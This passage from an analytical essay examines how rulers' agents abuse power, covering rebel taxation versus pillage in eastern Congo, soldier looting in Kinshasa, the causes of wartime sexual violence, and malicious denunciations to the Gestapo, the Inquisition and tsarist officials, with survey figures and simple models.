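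Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, tested it on such a group in eastern Congo. From 2005 the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel force, controlled most of Basile, a remote chiefdom in South Kivu. It levied poll taxes in 94 per cent of its villages and road tolls in 83 per cent, and the average household paid it about $65 a year. Armed groups attacked these villages half as often as others. The FDLR pillaged villages it did not control.

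In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched an operation called Kimia II against the FDLR. By December the rebels, outnumbered at least seven to one, had left the targeted villages without a fight. They resettled in the nearby forest, and the army did not guard the villages well enough to keep the rebels out. The government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so a rise in violence in Basile probably did not prompt it.

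The researchers interviewed 1,537 households in 239 villages and reconstructed each village's history back to 1995. They compared the villages the FDLR controlled in 2008 with the rest, before and after Kimia II. The table's first column gives the yearly level in the FDLR's villages before the operation, and the second gives the operation's estimated effect.

| | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with an FDLR attack | 7% | +24 points |
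| Villages with plunder | 7% | +20 points |
| Villages with a kidnapping | 6% | +23 points |
| Villages with a rape | 4% | +12 points |
| Taxes paid per household | $67 | −$27 |
| Value stolen per household | $0.50 | +$3.52 |

The details suggest that the rebels attacked to steal, rather than to take revenge or win the villages back. Attacks aimed at pillage rose by 22 percentage points, while attacks aimed at conquest did not rise. The raiders used informants to find the richer households and kidnapped men to carry the goods. Of 51 attacks that former FDLR fighters described to the researchers, 42 were for pillage. Poverty alone does not explain the change, because the rebels did not step up their attacks on villages where they still collected regularly.

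An average pillage yielded goods worth $5,465, while taxing a village brought in $17,902 a year, or about $1,490 a month. Rebels who pillaged a village instead of taxing it would therefore be worse off after 3.7 months, provided they could have stayed that long. This is a rough estimate, since a pillaged village can still pay some tax, but it suggests how soon rebels must expect to leave for pillage to be more profitable.

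The rise in attacks lasted four to five years, until the army was established and the rebels moved away. Villagers meanwhile paid less in total, even counting what the raiders stole, and most of what they still paid went informally to state officers. Whether they were better off depends on how one weighs a saving of about $24 a year per household against more kidnapping and rape. Henn and colleagues contrast this with the earlier Sun City peace agreement, under which the government took rebels into the army. The government regained territory without a rise in violence, but new armed groups multiplied afterwards, perhaps because rebellion had been shown to be a way to get a post.

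### Kinshasa in 1991 and 1993

The soldiers who looted Kinshasa belonged to the government's own army. Mobutu Sese Seko had ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, since 1965, and his government was running out of money. Copper earnings fell from $1.4 billion in 1988 to $218 million in 1994, according to IMF figures reported by the Mail & Guardian. Prices rose by 2,254 per cent in 1991, according to the IMF series that Watkins reproduces. Printing money to cover the gap made it worse, because inflation reduces the value of taxes between the day they fall due and the day the state collects them. *Zaïre's Hyperinflation, 1990-96* (Beaugrand, 1997) includes this effect in a model of the period.

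On 23 September 1991 soldiers in a pay dispute began looting Zaire's capital, and civilians joined in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Riots, Anarchy in Zaire Bring Devastation* that they emptied most businesses and many homes. One businessman said that 200 civilians had stripped his house before a dozen soldiers arrived and took what was left. Looters took cars from showrooms, drove them until the petrol ran out and stripped them by the roadside. They also wrecked the airport's control tower equipment. At least 200 people died, and French and Belgian troops evacuated some 20,000 foreigners.

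It is unclear how far Mobutu allowed the looting. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that opposition leaders accused him of inciting the mutiny to provoke Western intervention. In *Looting, Congo style*, the journalist Guy (2021) recalls that Mobutu kept his special protection unit fed and let the rank and file loot. But if Mobutu was unable to stop the mutiny, it may have looked much as if he had permitted it.

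In December 1992 the central bank began printing a five-million-zaire note, worth about $2, to pay soldiers and civil servants. Étienne Tshisekedi, the prime minister and Mobutu's rival, declared the note illegal. Mobutu threatened to close businesses that refused it and charge their owners with treason, according to Green Left's *Zaire's 'Caligula' clings to power*, but most traders refused it anyway. Soldiers paid in the new notes could not spend them, and on 28 January 1993 they went on a rampage.

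This time the soldiers terrorised the population instead of leading it. Human Rights Watch (1994) gives estimates of 300 to more than 1,000 dead, including many regular soldiers killed by Mobutu's presidential guard. His elite troops also used the chaos to attack opposition politicians, newspapers and churches. A month later, soldiers held some 400 legislators hostage for three days and demanded that parliament make merchants accept the notes. The soldiers evidently still wanted wages they could spend, even after two rounds of looting.

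### When the bargain pays

A ruler gains most from licensed looting when he does not expect to tax the victims later. He may be about to lose power, or his army may be crossing enemy territory he does not plan to keep, where looting also deprives the enemy of revenue. If he means to annex the territory, looting wrecks his own future tax base and gives the people there a reason to resist him.

Even a ruler who plans for the long term may let his soldiers loot in place of pay when his treasury is empty. By the figures from Basile, if one pillage ended a village's taxes for good, he would give up $17,902 a year to get $5,465 now, which is like borrowing at more than 300 per cent annual interest. He might accept those terms if his troops would otherwise mutiny within the week and nobody would lend him the money. He usually does worse out of looting than the soldiers do, because he saves only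 the wages that the loot replaces, while they may destroy far more than they carry off.

Letting soldiers loot instead of paying them is most dangerous to the ruler when they have no one else left to rob. Soldiers in a capital can loot only the city that supplies and finances the government. To stop them, the ruler needs a second force that he does pay. Mobutu needed his guard for this, but by late 1993 even the guard was reportedly going weeks without wages. Punishing looters, as Congolese military courts tried to do in 2025, does not feed unpaid soldiers. An armed group that can finance itself may also turn on its sponsor, as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces did in 2023.

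Mobutu stayed in power for more than five years after the first looting, but the losses were lasting. In May 1997, as rebels approached Kinshasa, Braid (1997), in *Mobutu's men go on final rampage*, found poor people still picking bricks out of a huge General Motors factory abandoned since the 1991 looting. Less than a mile away, soldiers had just emptied a cosmetics shop of £15,000 of stock. When the rebels took the city and ordered government troops to disarm, thousands of unpaid soldiers readily handed over their weapons, the Minnesota Daily reported.

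## Sexual violence by soldiers and police

Many soldiers blame rape on poverty, as others do looting. Maria Eriksson Baaz and Maria Stern interviewed 200 soldiers of the Congolese government army, whose wages were low and often went unpaid. Many of the men linked the army's rapes to their frustration at being unable to support a family, as they thought a man should. Wood describes rape in that army as informal pay that commanders broadly tolerated.

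Poverty explains rape less well than it explains looting. Schneider, Banholzer and Albarracin (2015), in *Ordered Rape*, argue that poverty does not explain why some attackers go on to torture and kill their victims, or the large differences between armed groups. The ruler also gains little from rape. Looting may reduce the wages he has to pay, but rape does not, because it gives soldiers nothing to live on.

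### Policy, strategy and practice

Wood classifies rape by armed forces according to what the commander does about it and why the soldier takes part. A commander can promote rape, tolerate it or effectively prohibit it. A soldier may act on his own preference, give in to pressure from his comrades or obey his superiors.

| Soldier's motive | Commander prohibits | Commander tolerates | Commander promotes |
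|---|---|---|---|
| Own preference | Rare | Practice | Policy |
| Pressure from comrades | Rare | Practice | Policy |
| Obedience | Rare | Does not arise | Policy |

Rape is a policy when the organisation orders it, authorises it or sets up institutions for it. The policy is also a strategy when it serves a military objective, such as driving an ethnic group out of a region. Some policies have other purposes. For example, the Japanese army forced women into military brothels during the Second World War as a way of avoiding widespread rape of civilians by its troops. Rape is a practice when soldiers start it without orders and their commanders tolerate it, so obedience cannot be a motive.

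The same army can commit sexual violence both as policy and as practice. Jelke Boesten, whose work on Peru's civil war Wood summarises, found that soldiers raped women publicly when they entered villages they suspected of helping the insurgents, and that interrogators used sexual torture on prisoners. Boesten counts both as policy. Soldiers also held girls and women near their bases for weeks and forced them into prostitution. When a family complained, the base commander sometimes made the soldier marry the victim or, more often, promise to marry her. No policy required these abductions, but the commanders' response shows that they had little intention of preventing them.

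A commander may tolerate rape even though it harms his organisation. If he enforced a ban, he could lose good fighters and the respect of his men, and he may not care much about the victims. Officers in the Congolese army feared that their own soldiers would revolt. But insurgents in El Salvador and Sri Lanka effectively prohibited the rape of civilians, even while fighting long and brutal wars.

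### Pressure from comrades

Soldiers at My Lai said they had been ordered to kill, but none said they had been ordered to rape. The commander on the ground, while ordering his men to kill, told one of them not to commit a rape. At the Winter Soldier Investigation, a public event that activists organised to publicise American atrocities, veterans described many other rapes in Vietnam. With one exception, they did not say that anyone had authorised the rapes, but several mentioned pressure from their comrades.

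A threshold model, of the kind the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to explain riots, shows how much this pressure can matter. Suppose that in a unit of ten men, one will commit an assault without any companions, another will join once one man has taken part, a third will join once two have, and so on up to the last man, who needs nine. The first man's act brings in the second, and eventually all ten take part, although nine of them would have done nothing alone. If the man who needed one companion is replaced by a man who needs two, nobody follows the first man.

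The two units differ only in that one man is slightly more reluctant, yet ten men commit rape in one unit and only one does in the other. A simple principal-agent model would not predict this difference, because it compares the commander's wishes with those of each soldier separately. Under that model, each unit has one potential offender. The threshold model may also help explain why rape in Vietnam varied so much from platoon to platoon, though differences between lieutenants could have produced the same pattern.

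Surveys can reach victims of sexual assault within the American forces, so the data on the role of peers is better there. In the year from September 2013, 2.1 per cent of women and 0.3 per cent of men on active duty were raped. These rapes were much more likely than those among civilians to involve several attackers, and victims who reported an assault often faced retaliation from comrades and unit leaders. Wood infers that groups of soldiers sustain the practice against the organisation's rules. The retaliation would be hard to explain if each rape were only the act of an individual, without any support from his peers.

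Dara Kay Cohen (2013), in *Explaining Rape during Civil War*, proposes that some groups encourage gang rape because it creates loyalty among recruits who were abducted or press-ganged, and who begin as frightened strangers with little reason to trust one another. On Cohen's account, commanders seldom plan the rapes. Senior members of small units take part and insist that the others do too, including the women.

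Cohen compiled data on rape in civil wars between 1980 and 2009, grading each side from no reports to widespread rape. Groups that recruited by force were more likely to commit rape, and former fighters in Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste described in interviews how it bonded them. Rebels also raped more where the state was weak and where they lived off contraband. This makes the effect of forced recruitment harder to isolate, because a group with smuggling income may be able to manage without willing recruits or civilian support. The bonding explanation therefore relies heavily on the interviews. It applies better to armies that seize men off the street than to a salaried police force.

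Peacetime attitudes to women cannot explain the whole pattern either. Wood reports that in 38 per cent of the civil wars with moderate or frequent rape, the opposing sides differed sharply in how often they committed it, though their recruits often came from the same society.

### Weak control and corrupt police

If soldiers and police rape for reasons of their own, tighter supervision should make rape less common. Butler and colleagues expected the worst abuses during conflict, where supervision was slack throughout the bureaucracy, and where information about the forces' conduct was hard to obtain. They found less sexual violence where governments controlled their forces closely. Reporting bias may make this finding more convincing. Victims can usually complain more safely in countries with accountable police, so we would expect more reports there even if the true rates were equal.

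Even so, Schneider and colleagues point out that national averages cannot show why individual officers commit rape. A country with loose control over its officers might have more rape because they do as they like, or because it is more often at war and commanders want them to terrorise civilians.

Corruption is another measure of how freely police act. Avera (2025), in *Corruption among government security forces and sexual violence against civilians*, compared countries in 2005–2008 and 2011, using a survey by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International on how corrupt people thought their police and military were. Reports of sexual violence by security forces were more likely where people thought the police were corrupt. Avera (2026), in *Sexual Violence by Government Security Forces*, reports no such association for military corruption.

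The difference makes sense because a policeman deals with civilians every day, in peace as well as war, and can use his power to arrest to demand sex as well as bribes. But the survey measured perceptions of corruption, and people who hear of rapes by policemen may rate the police as more corrupt as a result. The outcome was also either yes or no, so a country with one reported case counted the same as one with thousands.

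### Congolese fighters who heard orders

Schneider and colleagues think other researchers have overlooked commanders who control their men well and use that control to have civilians raped. In April and May 2009 their team interviewed 96 former members of seven armed groups, with an average age of 21, at reception centres in South Kivu. Interviewers asked whether anyone had ordered people in the respondent's unit to rape civilians, a question that was easier to answer than one about his own conduct.

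About half the respondents had served in more than one group, so the results count memberships rather than people. Of 123 answers about whether they had been ordered to rape, 23 (19 per cent) were yes. Orders to kill or harm civilians were more common, at 30 per cent. None of the 14 former government soldiers reported an order to rape, but all five former members of the FDLR did, as did five of the nine from the CNDP, a rebel group formed to protect Congolese Tutsi.

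The researchers then examined what was associated with hearing the order. They report the results as odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| | Odds of having heard an order to rape |
|---|---|
| Group had abducted the respondent | 3.9 times higher |
| He feared punishment | 4.2 times higher (weak evidence) |
| He received drugs as a reward | 5.6 times higher |
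| He did not get enough food | No clear difference |

An abducted fighter who feared punishment had an estimated 63 per cent probability of having heard the order, compared with 9 per cent for a volunteer without that fear. The first figure is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27 to 99 per cent. Hungry fighters were no more likely to report orders to rape, but their odds of reporting an order to attack villages were 2.3 times higher. This again suggests that looting and rape have different causes.

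The sample has weaknesses. The heads of the centres chose respondents from whoever was available, and a man who has taken part in rape has a motive to say that someone ordered it, which may be especially easy to say if he was abducted. But shame would have led some respondents to deny orders they had heard, and more respondents declined to answer about rape than about other abuses.

### How far the accounts conflict

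Cohen finds that forced recruitment is associated with rape, as do Schneider and colleagues, but they interpret the correlation in opposite ways. Cohen argues that abduction leaves fighters with weak bonds, which they then strengthen among themselves through rape. Schneider and colleagues see abduction as a sign of hierarchy, because a group needs organisation to seize recruits and threats to keep them. Another survey showing the same correlation would not establish which interpretation is right.

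The apparent conflict over control is easier to resolve. Let *u* be the amount of rape soldiers would commit if left to themselves, *k* the amount their commander wants, and *c* his degree of control, from 0 to 1. A simple way to combine them is

*R* = (1 − *c*)*u* + *ck*,

where *R* is the total. Set *u* to 10. If the commander wants no rape, raising his control from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the total from 8 to 2. If he wants 30, the same increase in control raises the total from 14 to 26. Better control brings the soldiers' conduct closer to what the commander wants, which helps civilians only if he wants less rape than his men do.

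Butler and colleagues tried to measure all rape, *R*, whereas the Congolese survey measured only orders to rape, which correspond to *ck*. That part of *R* grows with control whenever the commander wants any rape. The survey is therefore good evidence that some commanders ordered rape, but it cannot show that disciplined groups committed more rape overall. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine rape without orders.

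The two bodies of Congolese evidence largely agree about the government army, since none of the 200 soldiers Eriksson Baaz and Stern interviewed reported an order to rape either. Yet a few government officers may have given such orders. In February 2011 a Congolese court sentenced Lieutenant Colonel Kibibi Mutware to 20 years in prison for ordering mass rapes, after 49 women testified against him. He had come from the CNDP, whose fighters had joined the government army in 2009. Sara Meger, whom Wood cites, argues that the army's leadership did not order or condone sexual violence but that battalion commanders used it for strategic purposes. When commanders do this, rape is the battalion's policy, and the ruler in the capital either tolerates it or fails to stop it.

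### Separating orders from tolerance

A force's punishments are the best evidence of whether rape is its policy or a practice. Rape is clearly a policy if the force punishes men who refuse to rape, and a practice if the force forbids it on paper but seldom punishes anyone. Written rules and medical inspections of the victims also suggest a policy. The Islamic State, for example, issued regulations on the sexual slavery of Yazidi women. Rape of loyal or neutral civilians from the soldiers' own ethnic group suggests a practice, because it is difficult to see what strategy it would serve.

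However, the choice of victims can wrongly suggest that leaders called for the abuse. Avera used software to extract allegations from written reports and found that the victims in the Philippines changed with the president. Under Benigno Aquino they included leftists and human rights activists, while under Duterte police sexually exploited people connected to anti-drug operations. Avera concludes that leaders can determine who the victims are. That seems broadly right, but Duterte need not have said anything about sex. His campaign gave police power over drug suspects and their families, and officers who wanted to abuse that power would have found victims among them.

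Rulers can also promote rape without ordering it. Soviet intelligence officers warned Stalin that mass rape by his army as it advanced on Berlin would undermine his plans for postwar Germany. He replied, "We lecture our soldiers too much. Let them have some initiative." Wood considers this close to policy because Stalin knew about the rapes and chose not to punish them. *Do States Delegate Shameful Violence to Militias?* (Cohen and Nordås, 2015) examined whether governments leave rape to militias so that they can deny responsibility, and found that such delegation did not account for the patterns of sexual violence in conflicts from 1989 to 2009.

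Because explicit orders are hard to prove, prosecutors often rely on command responsibility. This doctrine makes a commander liable if he knew or should have known of his subordinates' crimes, had effective control over them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. But tolerance can also be hard to prove. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba on this basis in 2016, for rapes and other crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in June 2018, partly because they thought the trial court had misjudged what he could reasonably have done from another country.

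### Rape in detention

Soldiers who rape in a remote village may be far from any senior officer. In a prison or police station, superiors assign the guards and decide who may enter a cell, so they can less plausibly claim ignorance. Interrogators can also use sexual violence for official purposes, such as forcing a confession or extracting names, and the threat of it may frighten a prisoner's relatives and political allies. Shame helps keep victims quiet after their release.

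According to Wood, sexual torture of detainees is often a matter of policy, although the instructions may be vague. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders appear to have authorised the sexual humiliation of detainees as an interrogation method without directly ordering it. Guards and interrogators went further, and commanding officers knew of other abuses, including the rape of male prisoners. In Syria, a defector recalled the head of political security in Homs saying that "everything is allowed to punish" the government's opponents. An interrogator who heard this could pursue a private aim and believe, or later claim, that he was carrying out the ruler's wishes.

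In his annual report on sexual violence in conflict, published in August 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned Israel and Russia that he might add their forces to his list of parties credibly suspected of patterns of sexual violence. He was mainly concerned about how Israeli forces treated Palestinian detainees and how Russian forces treated Ukrainian prisoners of war. Israel rejected the allegations. It had also denied UN monitors access, which made it difficult to establish how systematic the abuse was.

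### What the counts miss

The same UN report documented more than 4,600 victims of sexual violence in conflicts during 2024, about a quarter more than the year before, and attributed most of the violence to non-state armed groups. The total includes only cases the UN could verify, so it depends on where UN staff can work and who dares to speak to them. An increase may mean more sexual violence, better access or both.

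Estimates of sexual violence in Congo differ widely. The UN mission there reported more than 30,000 cases in South Kivu between 2005 and 2007. Peterman, Palermo and Bredenkamp (2011, cited by Schneider and colleagues) used a general survey to estimate that up to 1.8 million Congolese women had been raped in their lifetimes. The two figures cover different areas and periods, and the second includes rape by husbands and neighbours. Wood notes that in some wars such men commit considerably more rape than armed forces do.

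Clinics provide more detail, but they mostly see the worst cases. Anna Maedl interviewed 25 women at a medical centre in South Kivu and took the frequency of gang rape as a sign that armed groups had planned the attacks. Schneider and colleagues reply that women with severe injuries, often from several attackers, were the most likely to need that centre. On Cohen's account, gang rape would be common even if commanders had not planned it. Men are even less likely than women to report rape, because many regard it as more shameful for a male victim, so the official figures may be especially incomplete for prisons that hold mostly men.

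## False denunciations and personal revenge

Soldiers who loot or rape act on their own desires, but when the motive is revenge, it is often a civilian's, and the officers who make the arrest may have nothing against the person they take away. In July 1935 a man telephoned the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, in Düsseldorf to report that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers searched the worker's flat the same day, found the leaflet in a sofa and arrested him and his wife. The caller, who was the wife's lover, had written the leaflet himself and hidden it during a visit. He had hoped to get rid of the husband and had not foreseen that the police would take the wife too. He eventually gave himself up, and a court sent him to prison for two and a half years. The sociologist Mann (1979) recounts the case from court records in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche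 Reaktion*.

### Two ways to use the state against an enemy

A civilian can denounce a rival by reporting him for an offence to enforcers who cannot easily check the charge. An enforcer can also use his office against his own enemy. *The Logic of Violence* (Kalyvas 2006) gives an example from Missouri during the American Civil War. In 1864 the Union army's inspector general found that many soldiers there had suffered at the hands of rebels and were prone to use their military power to punish personal enemies. He recommended bringing in troops from other states. In Kenya, a deputy police chief complained about critical posts by the blogger Albert Ojwang, who died in police custody after his arrest in June 2025.

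Some people act as both informer and enforcer. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents faked battles and painted guerrilla slogans on the walls to make the army believe that rebels had infiltrated the town. The agents did this so that they could run a protection racket there.

Kalyvas calls a denunciation malicious when its main motive is personal, whether or not the charge is true. During the Second World War, a woman in the Norwegian village of Telavaag told the German occupiers that British agents were passing through, after she had not received her share of the coffee the agents brought in. Her report was true, and the Germans burned the village down and deported all its men.

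### Names in exchange for force

Kalyvas, a political scientist, distinguishes selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have supposedly done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets people for where they live or which group they belong to. An army in an unfamiliar district has the force for selective violence but does not know who is feeding the rebels. The villagers may know, and they also have personal enemies, but most people are unwilling to kill someone themselves. Kalyvas therefore describes selective violence as a joint product: the armed group supplies the force and local people supply the names.

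Soldiers and police use informants to find enemies, and informants use them to settle private quarrels. An American captain in Iraq told CNN in 2003 that informants had sent his men after supposed al-Qaeda leaders whose actual offence was stealing a cow or marrying the girl the informant wanted. His unit called these raids the "Jerry Springer Show", after a television programme on which guests aired their family quarrels. In principal-agent terms, the informant is another agent with his own aims, but the ruler does not employ him and lacks his information.

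### When people denounce and when they keep quiet

Most communities contain enough hatred for denunciations to begin, so Kalyvas explains their frequency by the risk to the denouncer. In a civil war, the victim's family can take revenge by denouncing the denouncer to the other side. Suppose a villager values a rival's removal at *x* and his own life at *y*, and the chance that the family gets him killed in return is *q*. Denouncing is worth the risk only if

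*x* > *qy*.

Kalyvas illustrates this with *x* = 33 and *y* = 100, so the villager keeps quiet once the chance of retaliation passes about one in three. That chance depends on whether the other side can reach the village.

| Control of the village | Secret helpers of the other side | Denouncing them | Selective killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side, fully | Very few | Safe, but the charges are probably false | Rare |
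| One side, mostly | Some | Fairly safe | Common |
| Both sides, equally | Many | Too dangerous | Rare |

Kalyvas predicts that evenly contested villages (the last row) will be fairly peaceful for civilians, because anyone who denounces a neighbour there could be killed in turn. The prediction is surprising, since one would expect most of the killing where the two sides compete hardest for control.

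Kalyvas first tested the model on the Greek Civil War. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reviews later tests, which had mixed results. American military data on Vietnamese hamlets fit the model well. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents, killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they held fully or contested evenly. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, however, right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that guerrillas nearly controlled, because they got most of their information from guerrilla defectors. Israel also used selective violence more in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. Fear of retaliation among neighbours evidently protects people only while the armed force depends on neighbours for information.

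In a settled dictatorship the victim's family has no rival army to turn to, so denouncing someone is much safer. In several well-documented cases the authorities kept acting on denunciations for decades, although by the reasoning in the table's first row they should have grown sceptical and stopped.

### Denunciation in Spain and Russia

In *Denunciation and Social Control*, the sociologist Bergemann (2017) compared people who denounced others under pressure from the authorities with people who did so freely. Pressure should lead people to make whatever denunciations the authorities seem to want, while people who are free to choose should denounce those close to them whom they dislike.

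In Spain, Bergemann used 554 complaints that inquisitors' notaries recorded around Soria between 1486 and 1502. The Inquisition was hunting for Jewish converts to Christianity who secretly kept Jewish customs. Until 1500, inquisitors offered converts supposed protection from trial if they came forward within about 30 days and told everything they knew, including about others. In Russia, Bergemann used 453 denunciations for treason or insults to the ruler, nearly all from the reign of Mikhail, the first Romanov tsar. Free people gained nothing from the state by denouncing, but prisoners believed that it might get them released. Bergemann also counted as prisoners people who made an accusation while officials were arresting or beating them.

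| | Spain, under pressure | Spain, free | Russia, prisoners | Russia, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused more than one person | 23% | 13% | 18% | 3% |
| Accused someone from the same place | 48% (village) | 63% (village) | 81% (region) | 88% (region) |
| Accused someone already dead | 25% | 5% | No figure | No figure |
| Officials judged the charge fabricated | No figure | No figure | 74% | 28% |

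The figures for the dead are especially informative because naming a dead man could satisfy an inquisitor with little harm to anyone living, but could not hurt a rival. Prisoners in Russia cared less about whom they accused, and 32 per cent of them never named anyone.

The comparisons have weaknesses. Bergemann had to infer that the Spanish denouncers were mostly converts, and the crown expelled the Jews in 1492, between the two main groups of records. Russian officials may also have been more willing to disbelieve a prisoner. Pressure can also make people name those socially closer to them rather than strangers, as it did at a heresy trial in Giaveno, Italy, in 1335. There it also led them increasingly to name people whom others had already denounced.

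A true charge could also be trivial. One Russian got into trouble for saying that he had the same beard as the tsar. *Patrick Bergemann's "Judge Thy Neighbor"* (2019), a summary of Bergemann's later book, describes a quarrel between two Cossacks in August 1626. Ivashko Vezema told Ortem Zharenyi that he was sick of Zharenyi's boasting and had reported him to the tsar before. Zharenyi replied, "I wipe myself with your reports." Vezema denounced him because written reports would have contained the tsar's name. Zharenyi explained that he had meant only Vezema's spoken reports, and the authorities had Vezema beaten with cudgels.

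Bergemann's book *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019) adds the case of Nazi Germany and reaches the same conclusion, that people often denounce out of resentment when the authorities offer no incentives. Relying on volunteers also required fewer officers. The Gestapo had about one officer for every 10,000 residents, while the Soviet Union, where the state put more pressure on people to denounce, had one secret policeman for every 500.

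### Motives in the Gestapo files

Mann sampled 825 Gestapo files from Düsseldorf, covering 1933 to 1944. Reports from the public started 213 of the cases (26 per cent), more than any other source. Mann thought the true share was at least a third, because Nazi party offices passed on tips as their own and many files record only that the police had "learned" something.

Mann judged that 80 of the 213 denunciations (37 per cent) served to settle private conflicts and 50 (24 per cent) came from loyalty to the regime. The private conflicts included 28 between people in the same building and 15 within families. The Gestapo dropped most of the obviously private cases, but it first arrested a quarter of the people accused for personal reasons and held them for three days on average.

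Mann found no motive for the other 83 denunciations (39 per cent). The personal share is 37 per cent if none of those was personal and 77 per cent if all of them were. A claim that most Gestapo denunciations were personal therefore depends on assuming that the unexplained cases resemble the rest. The sample also comes from a single city. Gellately (2015), in *The Gestapo*, notes that fire and bombing destroyed nearly all such files, and that about 70,000 survived in Düsseldorf by chance.

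Even a complete case file can be misleading about motive, because denouncers had reason to profess loyalty and the people they accused had reason to allege spite. Waxman (2019), in a review of *Judge Thy Neighbor*, recounts that in the summer of 1942 the household staff of Maria von Lingen, a countess in Silesia, discovered that she had left her radio tuned to the BBC, which was illegal. A servant who reported this might have believed in Hitler, hated her employer or feared punishment for keeping quiet, and her statement to the police could have read the same in each case.

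Angela Rustemeyer, whom Bergemann cites, attributes the Russian denunciations to loyalty and a belief that the tsar's honour was sacred. Bergemann replies that too many of them were false for loyalty to explain them. This doesn't settle the question, because officials did not judge most of the free people's charges to be fabricated, and a loyal subject can be mistaken. Bergemann's stronger evidence is the pattern of who denounced whom, which does not rely on anyone's stated motive. Gellately (1997), in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*, argues that the German findings should make historians rethink what they mean by willingness, consent and support under a dictatorship. A woman who used the Gestapo to get rid of her husband helped the regime whether or not she supported it.

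### What screening can achieve

Rulers usually know that many denunciations are false, and they have officers screen them. Suppose that 30 per cent of 1,000 denunciations are false and that screening rejects half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones. These numbers are illustrative, although 30 per cent is close to the Russian figure for free people.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Denunciations | 700 | 300 |
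| Rejected | 70 | 150 |
| Punished | 630 | 150 |

Of the 780 people punished, 150 are innocent, or 19 per cent. If 74 per cent of the denunciations were false, as officials judged in the case of the Russian prisoners, the same screening would pass 234 true charges and 370 false ones, and 61 per cent of those punished would be innocent. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms from automated systems.

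A ruler may tolerate such errors because punishment can still deter opposition despite them. Suppose the 1,000 denunciations come from a district of 10,000 people, 1,400 of whom oppose him. If 30 per cent of the charges are false, an opponent has a 45 per cent chance of being punished and anyone else less than 2 per cent, so obedience is still much safer.

An armed group can deter informing even when most of the people it punishes are innocent, as long as they appear guilty. Peter Hart, whom Kalyvas cites, found that very few of the people the Irish Republican Army punished as informers between 1916 and 1923 had informed. British intelligence still judged the group's campaign against informers highly effective. Kalyvas argues that because informing is secret, neighbours cannot tell who was guilty and tend to assume that the victim must have done something. The deterrent fails if the mistakes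 are too obvious, which is one reason armed groups want local agents to vet the names.

### Rewards and penalties for informers

A ruler can reward informers to get more names, but rewards also attract people with nothing true to report. If a reward doubles the denunciations to 2,000 and half are false, the same screening passes 900 true charges and 500 false ones. The ruler catches 270 more opponents and punishes 350 more innocent people, and the innocent now make up 36 per cent of everyone punished. Rewards can do even more damage when they go to enforcers, as in Colombia, where they led soldiers to kill civilians and present them as guerrillas.

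Penalties for false reports have the opposite drawback. In the original example, officers rejected 220 denunciations, and 70 of those were true. If the ruler punished everyone whose report was rejected, nearly a third of the people he punished would have told the truth, and some honest witnesses would stay silent to avoid the risk. Suppose the penalty deters two thirds of the false reports and 30 per cent of the true ones. Screening then passes 441 true charges and 50 false ones. Only about 10 per cent of the people punished on those charges are innocent, but 189 more real opponents escape than before.

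The Nazi leadership wanted the public to denounce people but tried to deter malicious reports. Soon after the war began in 1939, the security chief Reinhard Heydrich called for a "people's reporting service" to mobilise the public against deviant behaviour. Two days after the outbreak of war, he had also ordered that people who maliciously made unjustified or exaggerated reports for personal reasons be sent to concentration camps. Denunciations in Mann's sample rose from 1939 and peaked in 1941. In February 1941 the Gestapo had to tell its offices to check motives closely when one spouse denounced the other, in case the denouncer merely wanted grounds for divorce.

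Other safeguards also deprive the ruler of information. Naming informers publicly would discourage lies, but American commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar gave up a plan to circulate a list of 1,400 suspects because few sheikhs would confirm or deny a name in front of other Iraqis. Officers from elsewhere have no local enemies, but they also know much less about who is lying. In Kenya in the 1950s the British paraded suspects before several hooded informers, expecting two or three of them to recognise any genuine rebel. This is a useful check if the informers are independent, but all three could come from one family with a grudge.

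## Lost support, lost informants and armies that do not fight

An army can check one informer against another only while people will still talk to it. Each looted house or wrongful arrest gives someone a reason to stop talking, and perhaps to help the other side. Political scientists use the term "backlash" for the resistance that abuse provokes. It can be a sudden uprising, but much of it builds slowly as victims' relatives join the rebels, witnesses keep quiet, and soldiers who used their posts to make money abandon them when an enemy arrives. The soldier who robs a house suffers little from this, because he keeps the money and the ruler loses the district months later.

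### Victims who become recruits

The best-known figures on recruitment come from two United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) surveys of former members of African extremist groups such as Al-Shabaab and Boko Haram. The first covered 718 people, 495 of whom had joined voluntarily. According to Global Issues' *Gov’t Actions, Not Religion, ‘Tipping Point’ for African Youths Joining Violent Extremism* (2017), 71 per cent of the volunteers attributed their final decision to join to a government action, such as the killing or arbitrary detention of a relative or friend.

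The second survey, published in 2023, covered 2,196 people in eight countries, and the number 71 turned up again with a different meaning. In its press release, UNDP wrote that nearly half of the respondents cited a specific trigger event, "with a striking 71 percent pointing to human rights abuse". Readers often take this to mean 71 per cent of all recruits. Slides by UNDP (2023) are clearer: 48 per cent of voluntary recruits had experienced a trigger event, and 71 per cent of that group named a human rights abuse. The share of all voluntary recruits is therefore

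0.48 × 0.71 = 0.34,

or about one in three. Even this may overstate the role of soldiers and police, because the press release attributes the abuses only "often" to state security forces. Nor do the surveys show a fall from 71 to 34 per cent, since the second sample was three times as large and the researchers may have defined a trigger differently.

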